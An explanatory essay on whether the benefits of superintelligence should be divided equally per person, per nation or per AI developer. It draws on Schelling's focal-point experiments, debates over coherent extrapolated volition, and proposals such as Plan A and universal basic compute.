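# Equal shares per person, per nation or per developer: rival ways to divide superintelligence

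## Focal points and three ways to divide equally

A superintelligence is an AI system that would far outperform people at nearly every intellectual task. If several companies or governments could each build one, they would have reason to race and perhaps sabotage each other, but also to agree in advance on who gets what. Equal division is a natural candidate because it is simple and requires no party to concede that another deserves more. But the parties would also have to agree on whether to give one share to each living person, each state, or each AI project able to build a superintelligence, and that choice determines where most of the benefits go.

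Game theorists would call the projects' situation a bargaining problem, because several agreements are better for everyone than no agreement, but the parties prefer different ones. A party's disagreement outcome is what it gets if they fail to agree. For rival AI projects, that might be a damaging race, a war between the states behind them, or victory for whoever finishes first. These outcomes can differ a good deal between parties. A project with a long lead may expect to do fairly well out of a race, so it has less reason to accept one share among many.

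Equal division is appealing partly because parties might settle on it without much argument, since each expects the others to expect it. Such an option is called a focal point, or Schelling point, after the economist who described the idea. Equal division is less clearly a focal point when there are several ways to divide equally.

### Matching without talking

The idea of a focal point comes from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling had spent five years in American foreign-aid offices, working largely on negotiations, and he told the Richmond Fed in an interview that this work led to his interest in such problems. In his opening example, a man loses his wife in a department store, and they have no plan for meeting. He cannot simply predict where she will go, because she will go where she predicts he will go, which depends on his prediction of her. They could continue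 this reasoning forever without choosing a floor. They can settle on a place if both find it obvious and each expects the other to find it obvious. People who make the same choice this way, without communicating or making a binding agreement, have achieved tacit coordination.

Schelling tried puzzles of this kind on a sample he admitted was unscientific, with about forty people answering most questions. Asked to name heads or tails and match a partner, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Of 41 people asked to divide $100 into two piles exactly as a partner did, 36 made two piles of $50. Asked where and when they would meet somebody in New York if no place or time had been set, most people chose Grand Central Station and nearly everyone chose noon.

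Prominence explains part of this success, and it depends on who the people are. Schelling expected ordinary people lost on a circular plain to head for the centre, but thought that only people versed in mathematics would look for each other at the centre of gravity of an irregular one. He considered uniqueness just as essential, because the couple cannot meet at the lost-and-found desk if the store has several. In his map puzzles, where two parachutists had to find each other, people chose the crossroads when the map had many houses and one crossroads, and most chose the house when it had one house and many crossroads. On one map of the second kind, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

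Schelling observed that houses may well be the most eye-catching things on a map, but if there are three and none stands out, two people who both head for a house have a one in three chance of meeting. People who see this may look instead for something duller that occurs only once. Another of his puzzles came closer to a real tie. People had to try to circle the same number as each other from a list of six, and 37 of 41 chose one of the first three, 7, 100 or 13, with 7 only slightly ahead of 100.

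A conflict of interest disrupted coordination much less. In one game, matching on heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and matching on tails reversed the prizes. Sixteen of 22 A's chose heads, and so did 15 of 22 B's, even though matching on tails would have paid B's more. Players disadvantaged by a focal point often go along with it because a mismatch pays nothing and no other option stands out as much. On this evidence, a large state might accept a rule that gives it little if no competing rule stood out as clearly, but coordination becomes harder when one does.

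One of Schelling's puzzles closely resembles a dispute about the unit of division. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must together pay $25 in tax, and each writes down what he will pay. If the two figures add up to less than $25, each has to pay the full $25. The logic is the same as in Schelling's puzzle about splitting a sum of money, where 36 of 40 people claimed exactly half. Yet 5 of the 6 richer players and 7 of the 10 poorer ones chose a split of $15 and $10, which equalises the tax per dollar earned rather than per taxpayer. When Schelling added family sizes, spending habits and other details to the question, most players on both sides chose to pay half. The samples are tiny, and he gives no count for the version with added details. Still, the players' choice between two equal divisions of the same sum depended on which figures they were given.

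### Bargaining in the open

AI companies and governments can talk to each other, so their problem is closer to open bargaining than to the department store example. In the tacit case, each party makes one choice that nobody can reply to, and a mismatch immediately produces the disagreement outcome. Parties who talk can make and refuse offers, trade one issue against another, threaten, and find combinations that none of them would have thought of alone. A compound rule, which joins two units of division (for instance by giving people one voting body and states another), is one such combination. These options might seem to make an obvious answer unnecessary.

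Schelling thought that focal points help settle bargains. In most bargains, both sides would accept any of a range of outcomes over no deal. Each side would give way somewhere in that range if it had to, and suspects the same of the other, so neither has a good reason to stand firm at one point rather than the point beside it. The talks can end only where each expects the other to retreat no further. A negotiator who comes down from 60 per cent to 50 can stand firm there, while one who comes down to 49 looks likely to keep conceding. The only argument for holding at 50 may be that there is no other obvious place to stop.

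Schelling's evidence for this was indirect. It consisted of the puzzles, in which people did match their answers, and his observation that long negotiations over complicated formulas tend to end on something crude, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to population or national product. Negotiators over contributions to UNRRA, the Allied relief agency of the Second World War, considered many formulas and settled on a flat 1 per cent of gross national product. As Schelling noted, the United States had wanted that formula, so American influence may explain some of the result. He also allowed that focal points have less force when people can talk, and that talk can change which option is focal. A more awkward problem for the division of superintelligence is that his crude formulas include both equal shares among the parties and shares in proportion to population.

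Open bargaining can also turn back into tacit bargaining. Schelling imagined two players who must agree by midnight and who each need a little time to change an offer. Eventually each must make a final offer without seeing the other's, so they are in effect playing the game without communication. Both know this from the start, so a player who likes the outcome that tacit bargaining would produce can refuse to agree until that point. Earlier talk still matters, because an offer already made may be the only thing on which the two can converge at the end.

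On this account, much of the skill in bargaining lies in framing the question before the talks begin. A committee dividing costs will think differently if its terms of reference mention "dues" rather than "taxes", or if its staff have prepared tables of national income rather than trade balances. By the same logic, the per-person division will seem obvious to delegates who are given population figures, and less so to delegates seated behind the name plates of states. Schelling advised anyone who dislikes the obvious outcome and cannot reframe the question to introduce so many definitions that the obvious one no longer stands out. Rival equal divisions may therefore be raised on purpose, since a party that expects to lose under one has a motive to bring up the others.

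### Resources, or a say in the goals

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between dividing resources and dividing influence over the goals that a superintelligence serves. Resources include the income that AI systems earn, the computing power they run on, and the matter and energy of space. Whoever holds a share of resources can spend it without asking the other holders. When influence is divided instead, a single system acts for everybody, and each share gives its holder some weight in that system's goals.

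Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, concerns the weight given to each person's wishes. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes it as asking what everyone would want if they knew what the AI knew, and doing what they would all predictably agree on. The essay *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* compares a single extrapolation of all humans, whose output affects everyone, with a separate extrapolation for each individual. The separate version is close to dividing resources, since each person's system would need resources of its own.

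A sixth of the computing power stays a sixth whatever the other holders do, but a sixth of the weight may be worth everything or nothing, depending on how the weights combine. If six projects have one vote each and a simple majority decides, any four of them can take the whole outcome and leave the other two with none of it, even though all six have equal weight.

*Moral public goods are a big deal*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that people with total control of their own resources will underfund the things they value in common, because each would rather spend on himself and let others fund the common good. It proposes distributing power broadly but keeping a government that can tax. The problem should be worse among eight billion separate owners than among six, so the unit of division matters for practical reasons as well as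 for fairness. The parties could also use different units for different things, such as dividing computing power by project and weight in the goals by person.

### Three units and what each would receive

Under the per-person rule, every living human gets the same share or weight. The case for it as a focal point rests on "one person, one vote", a principle that most people know and that requires only a head count. But the precedent is weaker than the slogan suggests, because countries apply it to their own elections, no world body elects its members that way, and even national electorates exclude children, whom the per-person rule would include.

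The per-nation rule gives every state the same share or weight, whatever its population. Its precedent is the United Nations Charter of 1945, which bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members (Article 2) and gives each member one vote in the General Assembly. Diplomats work under that convention every day, so it would come readily to mind in any negotiation between governments. But the Charter also gives five states a permanent seat and a veto on the Security Council, which suggests that the founders were less willing to treat states equally when the stakes were high.

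The per-developer rule gives the same share or weight to every AI project able to build superintelligence. No comparable document supports it. The argument for it is that the projects' choices decide the outcome, since their agreement is enough for a settlement and a refusal by any one of them may prevent one. In Schelling's $100 puzzle, the money is likewise split between the two people writing down claims, regardless of how many dependants each has. But the argument assumes that only the projects can upset a deal. A government that can close, seize or bomb a laboratory can also upset one, even if it has no AI project, so the others must take into account what happens if it rejects the deal.

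The table compares the rules. The populations and shares of the three large countries come from Worldometer, a statistics website. They are consistent with the UN projection of 8,300,678,395 people worldwide on July 1, 2026, which StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reproduces. The per-nation column counts the 193 UN members. The last column assumes six projects for illustration, because which projects count is in dispute.

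| Recipient | Population, 2026 | Per-person rule | Per-nation rule | Per-developer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,476,625,576 | 17.79% | 0.52% | none as a state |
| China | 1,412,914,089 | 17.02% | 0.52% | none as a state |
| United States | 349,035,494 | 4.20% | 0.52% | none as a state |
| Tuvalu | under 10,000 | about 0.0001% | 0.52% | none as a state |
| One AI project of six | – | none as a project | none as a project | 16.7% |

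In the per-person column, each country's figure is the sum of its residents' shares, which its government need not control. Population estimates vary too little to matter. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives populations of 342.6 million for the United States and 8.2 billion for the world, which again makes the American share about 4.2 per cent.

Moving from the per-person to the per-nation rule would cut India's share by a factor of 34 and that of the United States by a factor of eight, and would multiply Tuvalu's more than 4,000 times. The seven most populous countries, with just over half the world's people, would together receive 7 of 193 shares, or 3.6 per cent. Under the per-developer rule, each of six projects would receive as much as the per-person rule gives to 1.38 billion people, nearly the population of China. If all six projects were American companies,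 institutions in India, China and Tuvalu would receive only what the companies chose to pass on.

### Why symmetry cannot choose the unit

All three rules are equal divisions in a strict sense. If a fixed total is divided among *n* units, and the division must stay the same when any two units trade places, then each unit must get 1/*n* of the total, because swapping two unequal shares would change the division. Symmetry therefore determines the shares once the parties have chosen the units, but it doesn't help them choose between people, nations and developers.

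Each rule is therefore equal by its own measure and unequal by the other two. The per-person rule gives any two people the same share, but it gives India far more than Tuvalu. The per-nation rule gives both countries the same share, so if each government then divided its share equally among its residents, a Tuvaluan would receive well over 100,000 times as much as an Indian. The per-developer rule gives the leading project and the weakest qualifying one the same share, and gives nobody else a share by right. The per-person and per-nation rules would produce the same shares only if all 193 states had the same population, about 43 million each.

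Schelling had already attacked the idea that symmetry settles bargains by itself. Game theorists such as John Nash and John Harsanyi had built symmetry into their theories as an axiom. Harsanyi assumed that a rational bargainer does not expect a rational opponent to grant larger concessions than he would make himself under similar conditions. Schelling asked what mistake two people dividing $100 would be making if both confidently expected an $80–$20 split. He could find none, since each would be right about the other. Two players can divide $100 to the nearest cent in 9,999 ways that leave both of them something, and symmetry is one of several clues that can help them settle on the same one. It may be a very good clue, but only observation can show how good it is.

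He went further in a footnote, writing that even within mathematics there are "too many types of uniqueness or symmetry" to yield an unambiguous rule. Nash's theory selects the outcome that maximizes the product of the two players' gains, while a theory by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite gives a different solution, so two mathematicians could each arrive at a unique answer and still fail to match. He was discussing formulas for two players whose identity nobody questioned. Parties who also dispute who or what the players are can fail to match on that too.

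A defender of the per-person rule can reply that people are the more basic unit, because states and companies matter only for what they do to people. This argument about fairness is hard to reject. But a focal point depends on what the parties expect of each other, so the argument helps make the per-person rule a focal point only if each party expects the others to be influenced by it. Schelling thought fairness and focal points were related, because a result's evident fairness draws attention to it. He also thought that some of what passes for moral pressure in negotiations is really this power to focus expectations.

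In the worst case, the rivalry between the three rules would make agreement very unlikely. If six projects had to choose a rule without talking, and each chose at random because all three rules were equally prominent, the chance that all six would name the same rule would be 1 in 243. But the rules are probably not equally prominent to the people choosing, and those people could talk. They might also do what Schelling's map readers did when the map had too many houses, and settle on something that occurs only once, such as the existing distribution of power or the first proposal anybody made.

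Coordination without communication depends on one option standing out, so it is therefore an open and largely empirical question whether having several plausible equal divisions prevents it. If it does, people who face two or three such divisions should mismatch more often, take longer to agree, hold out for the unit that favours them, or abandon equality for another focal point. If it does not, either one unit should win in most settings because of who takes part and how the question is framed, or the parties should settle on a compound rule.

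## The dispute over whose wishes a superintelligence should serve

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have argued about the unit of division since at least 2004. Most of the debate has been about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV).

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV; Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. It is actually in box B. A friend who knows this and wants to help will give him box B, since Fred would have asked for it had he known. CEV applies this reasoning to all of humanity and takes it much further. The AI would estimate what each person would want after learning more, thinking for longer and becoming more like the person they wish to be, alongside everyone else doing the same. It would then act on the wishes that most people turned out to share.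 In Arbital's example, it should prevent an AI from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but it should not decide pizza toppings, because people would still disagree about them.

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a per-person rule for dividing influence over a superintelligence's goals. Its extrapolation base, the people whose minds the AI models to extrapolate their wishes, is every living human, each with equal weight. The majority does not always prevail, because a strong and settled preference among 10 per cent of people may cancel a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. The AI also needs more agreement to steer towards a particular future than to avoid one.

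### Advice with the names removed

In 2004, Yudkowsky wanted, among other things, to give the programmers no larger vote than anyone else and to leave nobody a reason to fight over the AI's starting design. Critics asked what he would say to Dennis, an imaginary man who thinks fairness requires that Dennis own the world. Yudkowsky asked them in return what policy he should follow, and warned that he would delete the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. Under that rule, advisers can't get the world by recommending themselves, and nobody except Dennis wants Dennis to have it.

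Yudkowsky applied the same idea to imaginary al-Qaeda programmers who are competent and afraid of making a terrible mistake. They consider what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was writing a superintelligence. The American would ignore an instruction to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice general enough that they would take it themselves. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to extrapolate the wishes of the whole world, since they could not get him to extrapolate only those of Muslims.

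Arbital argues that including everyone's wishes is a focal point for agreement. In its example, Alice and Bob expect their extrapolated volitions (EVs) to differ, and each would like a future AI to follow his or her own. Alice seeks support from Carol, Dennis and Evelyn. Nobody's EV has been computed yet, so she would have to persuade them without any results that hers is likelier than Bob's to match theirs. But if they want a match with their own EVs, they would do better to include those directly, so everyone may as well settle on "the obvious Schelling point of extrapolating everyone's EVs". Arbital compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree on the experimental method. A method is easier to agree on before it has produced an answer, and an early agreement leaves time to set up checks on whoever eventually builds the AI.

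The argument works well against one person who asks for special treatment, but it does not determine the unit of division. "Give each state an equal share" and "give each capable AI project an equal share" name no particular state or project, so both would survive Yudkowsky's deletions. This problem is hard to see in the story about Alice because all five characters take part in the discussion, which makes "everyone here" and "everyone alive" look like the same group. Five heads of AI projects could follow the same reasoning and conclude that the AI should extrapolate the five of them.

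The al-Qaeda example has a similar gap. Yudkowsky put Muslims at a quarter of the world's population. If the only two capable projects were his and al-Qaeda's, an equal split between projects would give al-Qaeda's programmers half the weight, while the per-person rule would give a quarter to all Muslims, most of whom do not share al-Qaeda's aims. The programmers would choose the per-person rule only if they feared their own errors more than they wanted influence. Yudkowsky acknowledged this. He set aside projects that simply want to take over the world or lack the moral caution to suspect that they are flawed, and asked whether the rest would still have anything to fight over. He wrote that he did not know, and that he knew of at most one project with that much caution.

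### Why living humans?

Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of its base. First, people might be wrong to think that mammals' wishes should count, and if they are right, their own extrapolated wishes will include concern for mammals anyway. Second, mammals might turn out to have extrapolated wishes that humans would find appalling. Third, mammals do not sponsor the project, allow it to proceed, or get angry if it ignores them. Arbital concedes that the first two reasons would work just as well for contributors who wanted to extrapolate only their own wishes, since they too might be wrong to include everyone and might be appalled by other people's extrapolated wishes. The case for including all humans and no other mammals therefore rests on the third reason, which is political.

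The same reason excludes the dead. The physicist Leo Szilard, for example, cannot object to being left out, and if most living people's extrapolated wishes favour including him, the AI can add him later. Arbital describes "the people who are still alive" as a simple group to define, and one that includes everybody in the current political process. But it also includes infants and tribes that have never heard of AI, who can neither support nor oppose the project. Arbital includes them because ignoring the powerless seems unkind, they will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if they were left out, and including them keeps the boundary simple.

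These reasons don't all favour living humans. If people belong in the base because they can help or obstruct the project, a finance minister has a better claim than an infant, and more powerful people should get more weight. That standard also favours contributors, and states, which can fund, license or close a laboratory. Simplicity favours living humans over contributors, since somebody has to decide who contributed and how much, but it doesn't clearly favour them over states. The UN has only 193 member states, and although disputes such as the status of Taiwan remain, there are also unclear cases of who counts as a living human. Arbital itself mentions "retrievable cryonics patients (if any)", people frozen in the hope that doctors can one day revive them.

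Decency towards the powerless is the only one of these reasons that clearly favours equal shares per person. It is a good reason, but a moral one, and CEV appealed partly because people who disagree about morality could accept it before settling their disagreements.

There is some evidence that living humans are the obvious choice, because even a critic of the idea granted it. An early essay in favour of a selective CEV, which would extrapolate only a chosen group, accepted that people would naturally think of all humankind without having to communicate. The author then asked readers to name a smaller group quickly. He thought of Nobel Prize winners, preferably without the Peace Prize, and suspected that others would too. He also thought that choosing the AI's own programmers would seem too arbitrary to win support. These are one person's intuitions, posted on a small online forum, and several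 commenters rejected the laureates, partly because success in science is little evidence of character.

The essay's practical objection is harder to dismiss. A boundary that is easy to state may still be very hard to implement, because the builders might need detailed recordings of more than seven billion brains, including those of people who refuse. One commenter proposed drawing a random sample by lottery, which would give each person an equal chance of being in the base and require far fewer recordings.

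### Five other ways to assign weight

A commenter on the Arbital page reused the story's characters to dispute that extrapolating everyone's wishes is the obvious choice. Alice, Bob and the others may lack a moral argument, the commenter wrote, "but they can surely have an argument". Alice wants equal weight for each living person. Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants each person's weight to be proportional to their current influence. Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants to count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, wants to count the people who would have existed in future generations. The commenter called these a tiny fraction of the plausible alternatives and thought none was a strong focal point, or at least not one strong enough to prevent people from arguing for another.

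The rules would distribute weight very differently. Dennis's would give most of it to dead people, and Bob's might give most of it to animals. The list omits states and AI projects, although their advocates would have at least as much bargaining power as Evelyn. Carol's and Evelyn's proposals fit their own circumstances, as Schelling would lead one to expect.

But a rule can be focal even if people can argue against it. Anyone can argue for tails, and most of Schelling's respondents still chose heads because they expected their partners to choose it. The commenter's list would refute Arbital's claim only if people were about as likely to expect one of the other four rules as Alice's, and the comment offers no evidence of that. Alice's rule is probably the best guess of the five for which one strangers would name. The list is a stronger objection in open bargaining, where Carol can refuse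 to sign and give a reason.

The commenter's second objection concerns that refusal. If the point of sharing influence is to get people to cooperate, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence to remove any incentive to defect. Equal weight instead gives almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved a reason to defect. Suppose a researcher thinks she would have a one in a million chance of deciding the outcome without an agreement. Equal weight among 8.3 billion people would cut her influence by a factor of about 8,300. She might still accept if a fight would probably ruin the outcome for everyone, but she would be giving up a great deal, and the agreement needs her cooperation.

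Giving each party enough to cooperate is not a complete rule either. It sets only a minimum for each party, equal to what that party expects to get without an agreement. If the minimums add up to less than the whole, the parties still have to divide the remainder, and they can again do it equally by person, by state or by project. If the parties are optimistic about winning a race, the minimums may add up to more than the whole, and then no division will satisfy everyone.

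The commenter also imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying to behave decently. They could redistribute all resources equally among living humans or leave everything as it is, and people could reasonably object to either. The existing distribution is therefore a rival to all the equal divisions, with the advantage that it requires no action.

### Would abundance make the choice unimportant?

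One reply is that a superintelligence would create so much wealth that nobody would need to care how it is divided. The commenter agreed that this holds for people who only want happy, normal lives. Someone who wants a good house, good health and time with her family might get all of that from a tiny fraction of a per-person share. But the wealth still has to reach her, and the per-developer rule does not guarantee that.

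But many people also care about the world beyond their own lives. One person might want as many happy people as possible to exist, and another might want wild places left untouched across the galaxy. Each goal can use any amount of resources, and resources spent on one are unavailable for the other. Growth does not help these people agree, because it does not change the shares. Under the per-nation rule, for example, India's share would shrink just as sharply if the economy were a billion times larger than today's. The commenter added that these wider preferences matter most from an altruistic point of view.

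Arbital's discussion of animals suggests that such conflicts may often be resolved with little sacrifice. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once a superintelligence could supply whatever else they wanted, so a small minority who cared strongly could use its influence to secure their protection. This works when one side cares much more than the other, but not when both care intensely. It also depends on what happens if the bargaining breaks down.

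Giving each person equal weight can still let a small minority take everything, as a note that Yudkowsky added to the Arbital page in 2023 shows. He credits the point to Thomas Cederborg, who examined a method in which delegates bargain on people's behalf and, if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and that any other dictator would create heaven for all. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, the other 99 per cent can expect 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 from the random choice. They would be slightly better off giving the 1 per cent every resource in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky accepted that this was reason enough not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining.

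Some writers have a different reason for thinking the choice of base matters less than this. They think most people's wishes might turn out tolerably well after enough reflection. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a forum post, rejects the idea that the traits of a dictator or a scammer would make his extrapolated wishes worse than those of a random non-human mammal or a current chatbot. The post applies this to people who would rather have an American AI first than slow down and risk a Chinese one with Xi Jinping's values. If the claim is right, the parties have less reason to fight over whose wishes the AI extrapolates. The title of another post, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad*, states the opposing view. One contributor to that discussion guessed that around 1 per cent of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure. A sadistic streak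 is far from a wish to create hell, but the proportion happens to match the one in Cederborg's example.

### A veto for the contributors

The reply to the commenter who proposed the five weightings expressed doubt that it would satisfy him, and pointed to new sections on why CEV should include everyone and on what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. In that problem, suppose that 90 per cent of people, even after full reflection, would make it legal to create artificial people and hurt them, so long as the 90 per cent had rights themselves. The people who fund and build the AI are in the minority that finds this monstrous. They could seize control, or look at the result in advance and override it if they disliked it, but either would defeat the purpose of CEV. Arbital suggests a three-stage procedure instead.

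1. The AI extrapolates everyone's CEV. It then extrapolates a separate CEV for the contributors alone, giving each of them weight in proportion to his contribution, and this second CEV votes yes or no on the first. It cannot amend anything. If it votes yes, the AI carries out everyone's CEV and the procedure ends.
2. If it votes no, the AI starts again from all living humans but discards any part of their extrapolated decision-making that would show no concern for others if it held unchecked power. The contributors' CEV votes yes or no on this fallback, and the AI carries it out if the vote is yes.
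3. After a second no, the AI shuts down safely, and people either rethink the project or turn to some plan they agreed on beforehand.

Under this procedure, living people count equally in determining the AI's goals. Contributors then decide whether the AI may pursue those goals, and each person's influence on that decision depends on what they contributed, which distinguishes the procedure from the per-developer rule. The UN has a similar arrangement, with an assembly where each member has one vote and powers that can veto. But no single contributor has a veto here, because the procedure combines the contributors' extrapolated wishes into one decision.

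A veto normally brings bargaining power, because its holder can threaten to block a deal until the others offer more. Arbital tries to prevent this by removing certain thoughts from the extrapolation. The AI deletes the extrapolated public's worries about the coming vote, so that people don't change their wishes to please the contributors. It also deletes the contributors' hope that the fallback would suit them better, so that they judge only whether the first result is too horrible to allow. If these deletions work, the veto only protects the contributors from disaster. That would reassure an investor who fears a monstrous majority but offers little to one who wants a larger say in how the future goes, so it only partly answers the commenter's second objection.

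The proposal also departs from what Yudkowsky wrote in 2004. He had considered the possibility that only 20 per cent of people would be nice, but thought it dangerous to adjust CEV in advance to rule this out, because extra rules would add errors and might exclude something better than the programmers could imagine. He did allow the programmers to stop the project, or to let a single "Last Judge" inspect the result and answer yes or no: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." The contributors' vote is such an off switch, but the fallback is closer to a steering wheel because it removes some of what people would otherwise have wanted. Arbital defends the removal as poetic justice, on the grounds that people who think it acceptable to disregard others can hardly complain when others disregard them.

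Measuring contributions may be the hardest part to agree on. Arbital suggests some mix of what people did, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. The last would favour a poor donor who gave all her savings over a rich one who gave far more money but a smaller share of his wealth. It is also unclear whether choosing not to oppose the project counts as a contribution. In Arbital's example, Fred funds the project, Grace works on it and Evelyn merely decides not to oppose it, yet all three are called its sponsors. If restraint counts, a government that could have closed the laboratory and chose not to has a claim to a large part of the contributors' vote.

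### One vote each, or a deal among the powerful

The argument resumed in 2025 in the comments on *Moral Alignment*, a LessWrong forum post calling for AI to be good for all sentient beings. One commenter objected that CEV unjustly takes only humans as a source of values. Another, whom a participant addresses as Habryka, replied that this confuses morality with game theory. Habryka argued that each person would ideally like the AI to follow only their own values, which already include any concern they have for animals. In Habryka's view, people belong in CEV's base because others have to coordinate with them to get the AI built, and humans are a "natural coalition" that controls what future AI systems will care about. Habryka allowed in a footnote that powerful AI systems might have to join the coalition too.

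A sceptic objected that if bargaining determines the base, AI company employees and heads of state will have far more weight than anyone else, which is unattractive and isn't what people usually mean by CEV. Habryka answered that equal weight for all of humanity is still the best focal point in current society, and that "each alive human one vote" seemed to him the most obvious version. He was open to a better proposal. He cared much more about avoiding a fight over world domination than about the exact weights, and feared that more complicated rules would leave people fighting over which rule to use.

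The sceptic knew of no bargaining problem that people had solved by weighing the preferences of everyone in the world equally, and noted that most democracies don't weigh even their own citizens' preferences equally. He thought it far more likely that a few powerful people, some of them representing nations or other large groups, would negotiate an ad hoc distribution. He considered equal weighting too implausible to be worth discussing as a practical solution.

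Habryka offered two further arguments. The first was that the parties to any deal will want to check the instructions that the AI receives, and simple principles are easier to check than complicated ones. This is a good argument against a long table of negotiated weights, since the parties would be suspicious of each number, but it does not favour persons over other units. An auditor could check an instruction to weigh 193 states equally, or six projects equally, at least as easily as an instruction to weigh all persons equally.

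His second argument was that an unequal deal would probably not hold, because people who expected to lose under it would panic and race, and in most such cases there would be no good agreement. This may be true, but it does not make an equal deal more likely. If the sceptic is right that the powerful will not accept equality, and Habryka is right that the rest will not tolerate much inequality, the parties will fail to agree. Habryka's indifference to the exact weights also weakens his bargaining position, since someone who would accept almost any reasonable rule to avoid a fight should accept the per-nation rule if a stubborn government proposes it first.

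The two sides also disagreed about precedent. Habryka thought "one person, one vote" was surprisingly close to how people already govern themselves, so extending it to the world would be a relatively small step. One commenter replied that governments gave ordinary people power because their work was too valuable to waste, a motive that may not last. Another said that nobody holds referendums on whether to fire nuclear weapons. Habryka answered that nuclear decisions have to be fast, but choosing an AI's values doesn't unless there is a race. The sceptic's own precedent is weaker than it sounds, because there have been few occasions to bargain over the whole world's future. In the closest cases, such as the founding of the UN, the members were states.

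Another commenter argued that the presence of powerful people is the best reason to insist on equality. Those who expect to lose from a deal among the powerful can resist it only by uniting behind something obvious. But vegans may want animals included, others may want future generations or dead ancestors, and if each group refuses to join until it gets its way, the opposition never forms. He thought ordinary people need a focal point more than the powerful do, because billions of people cannot talk their way to an ad hoc division as a handful of negotiators in a room can.

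## Proposals to share computing power and space

Most concrete plans for dividing the benefits of advanced AI give each person one share. In some plans, that means every living human, and in others, every citizen of the country that pays. Most of the plans also need governments to set them up and enforce them. A plan that appears to follow the per-person rule can therefore give most of humanity nothing, or leave a government in control of its people's shares.

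### What Plan A divides

The most detailed plan is Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040* (July 2026) by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit group of forecasters. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

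Plan A gives the United States and China control over AI development. They jointly control the supply of new AI chips and move about 98.5 per cent of existing chips into data centres that both can inspect. Their companies keep training AI systems, but under a limit on capabilities that both countries raise together, at the same rate. China gains from this because it is behind when the deal begins, and the deal effectively forces a tie. Other states get access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and some of the future wealth, but almost no vote. Astral Codex Ten calls their inclusion "a nice gesture", since no other country could do much with AI anyway. The plan is close to the per-developer rule, except that the shares go to two governments instead of to the projects.

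The plan pays income to individuals through a "citizen's dividend". The dividend starts at $25,000 per person per year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjustment for falling prices, because it is tied to the production of computing power. It is less clear which countries' citizens would receive it. Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, a brokerage news item, describes a payment by the US government. Yet a footnote that one reader quoted under the AI Futures Project announcement credits the dividend with helping to raise "real wealth for the average human" about 200-fold during the 2030s. If "average" refers to a typical human, the dividend would have to reach people outside the United States. If it means total wealth divided by population, the average could rise that much even if one person owned everything. Paying $25,000 to each of 349 million Americans would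 cost about $8.7 trillion, which would come to about $1,050 each if divided among everyone alive.

Space also goes to individuals, apparently to everyone. The details are in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance, because the team feared that describing the auction of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. According to readers of the epilogue, everyone receives a claim worth, in expectation, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and may sell it. A fraction that small makes sense only if all humans receive one. Delegates negotiate a treaty on space, and owners of space must obey a few universal rules, including bans on slavery and torture.

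One reason for sharing space widely is to discourage people from competing for larger shares before the division. According to a critic, the supplement warns that people who expect bargaining power to settle the shares will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the risks. An equal share per person removes most of that incentive, since getting richer or building a larger data centre would not increase anyone's share, though copying a digital mind might. A reader who defended the plan also argued that an average fairly clever person should be able to read a one-paragraph explanation and see why it is fair. The same reader wanted a paragraph like that for CEV but did not have one. Equal claims to galaxies are easier to explain than equal weight in CEV's extrapolation, which makes them a better candidate for a focal point.

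The supplement also considers departures from a single equal handout. One would reserve 10 per cent of resources for people who behaved altruistically. Another would release space in stages, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century, 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. Staging reduces what anyone can win in the first round and lets later generations correct mistakes. It also postpones most of the bargaining to a time when some parties may be much stronger than others, so it discourages jockeying only if people trust the later rounds to be fair.

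### A trillion tokens, or a slice of the Sun

On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the idea of dividing computing power instead, which he called "universal basic compute". Everybody would get a share of the computing power behind GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, to use, resell or donate, according to the transcription in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*. His reason, as quoted in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, was that "you own like part of the productivity". TechSpot noted that he never went into further detail.

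Altman was more specific about the recipients in a July 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von, which Fortune (2025) covered. According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he imagined giving each of the world's eight billion people a trillion tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use of their models. People could trade their tokens, pool them for projects or sell them. He preferred this to a monthly cheque because he wanted people to own something that would grow in value.

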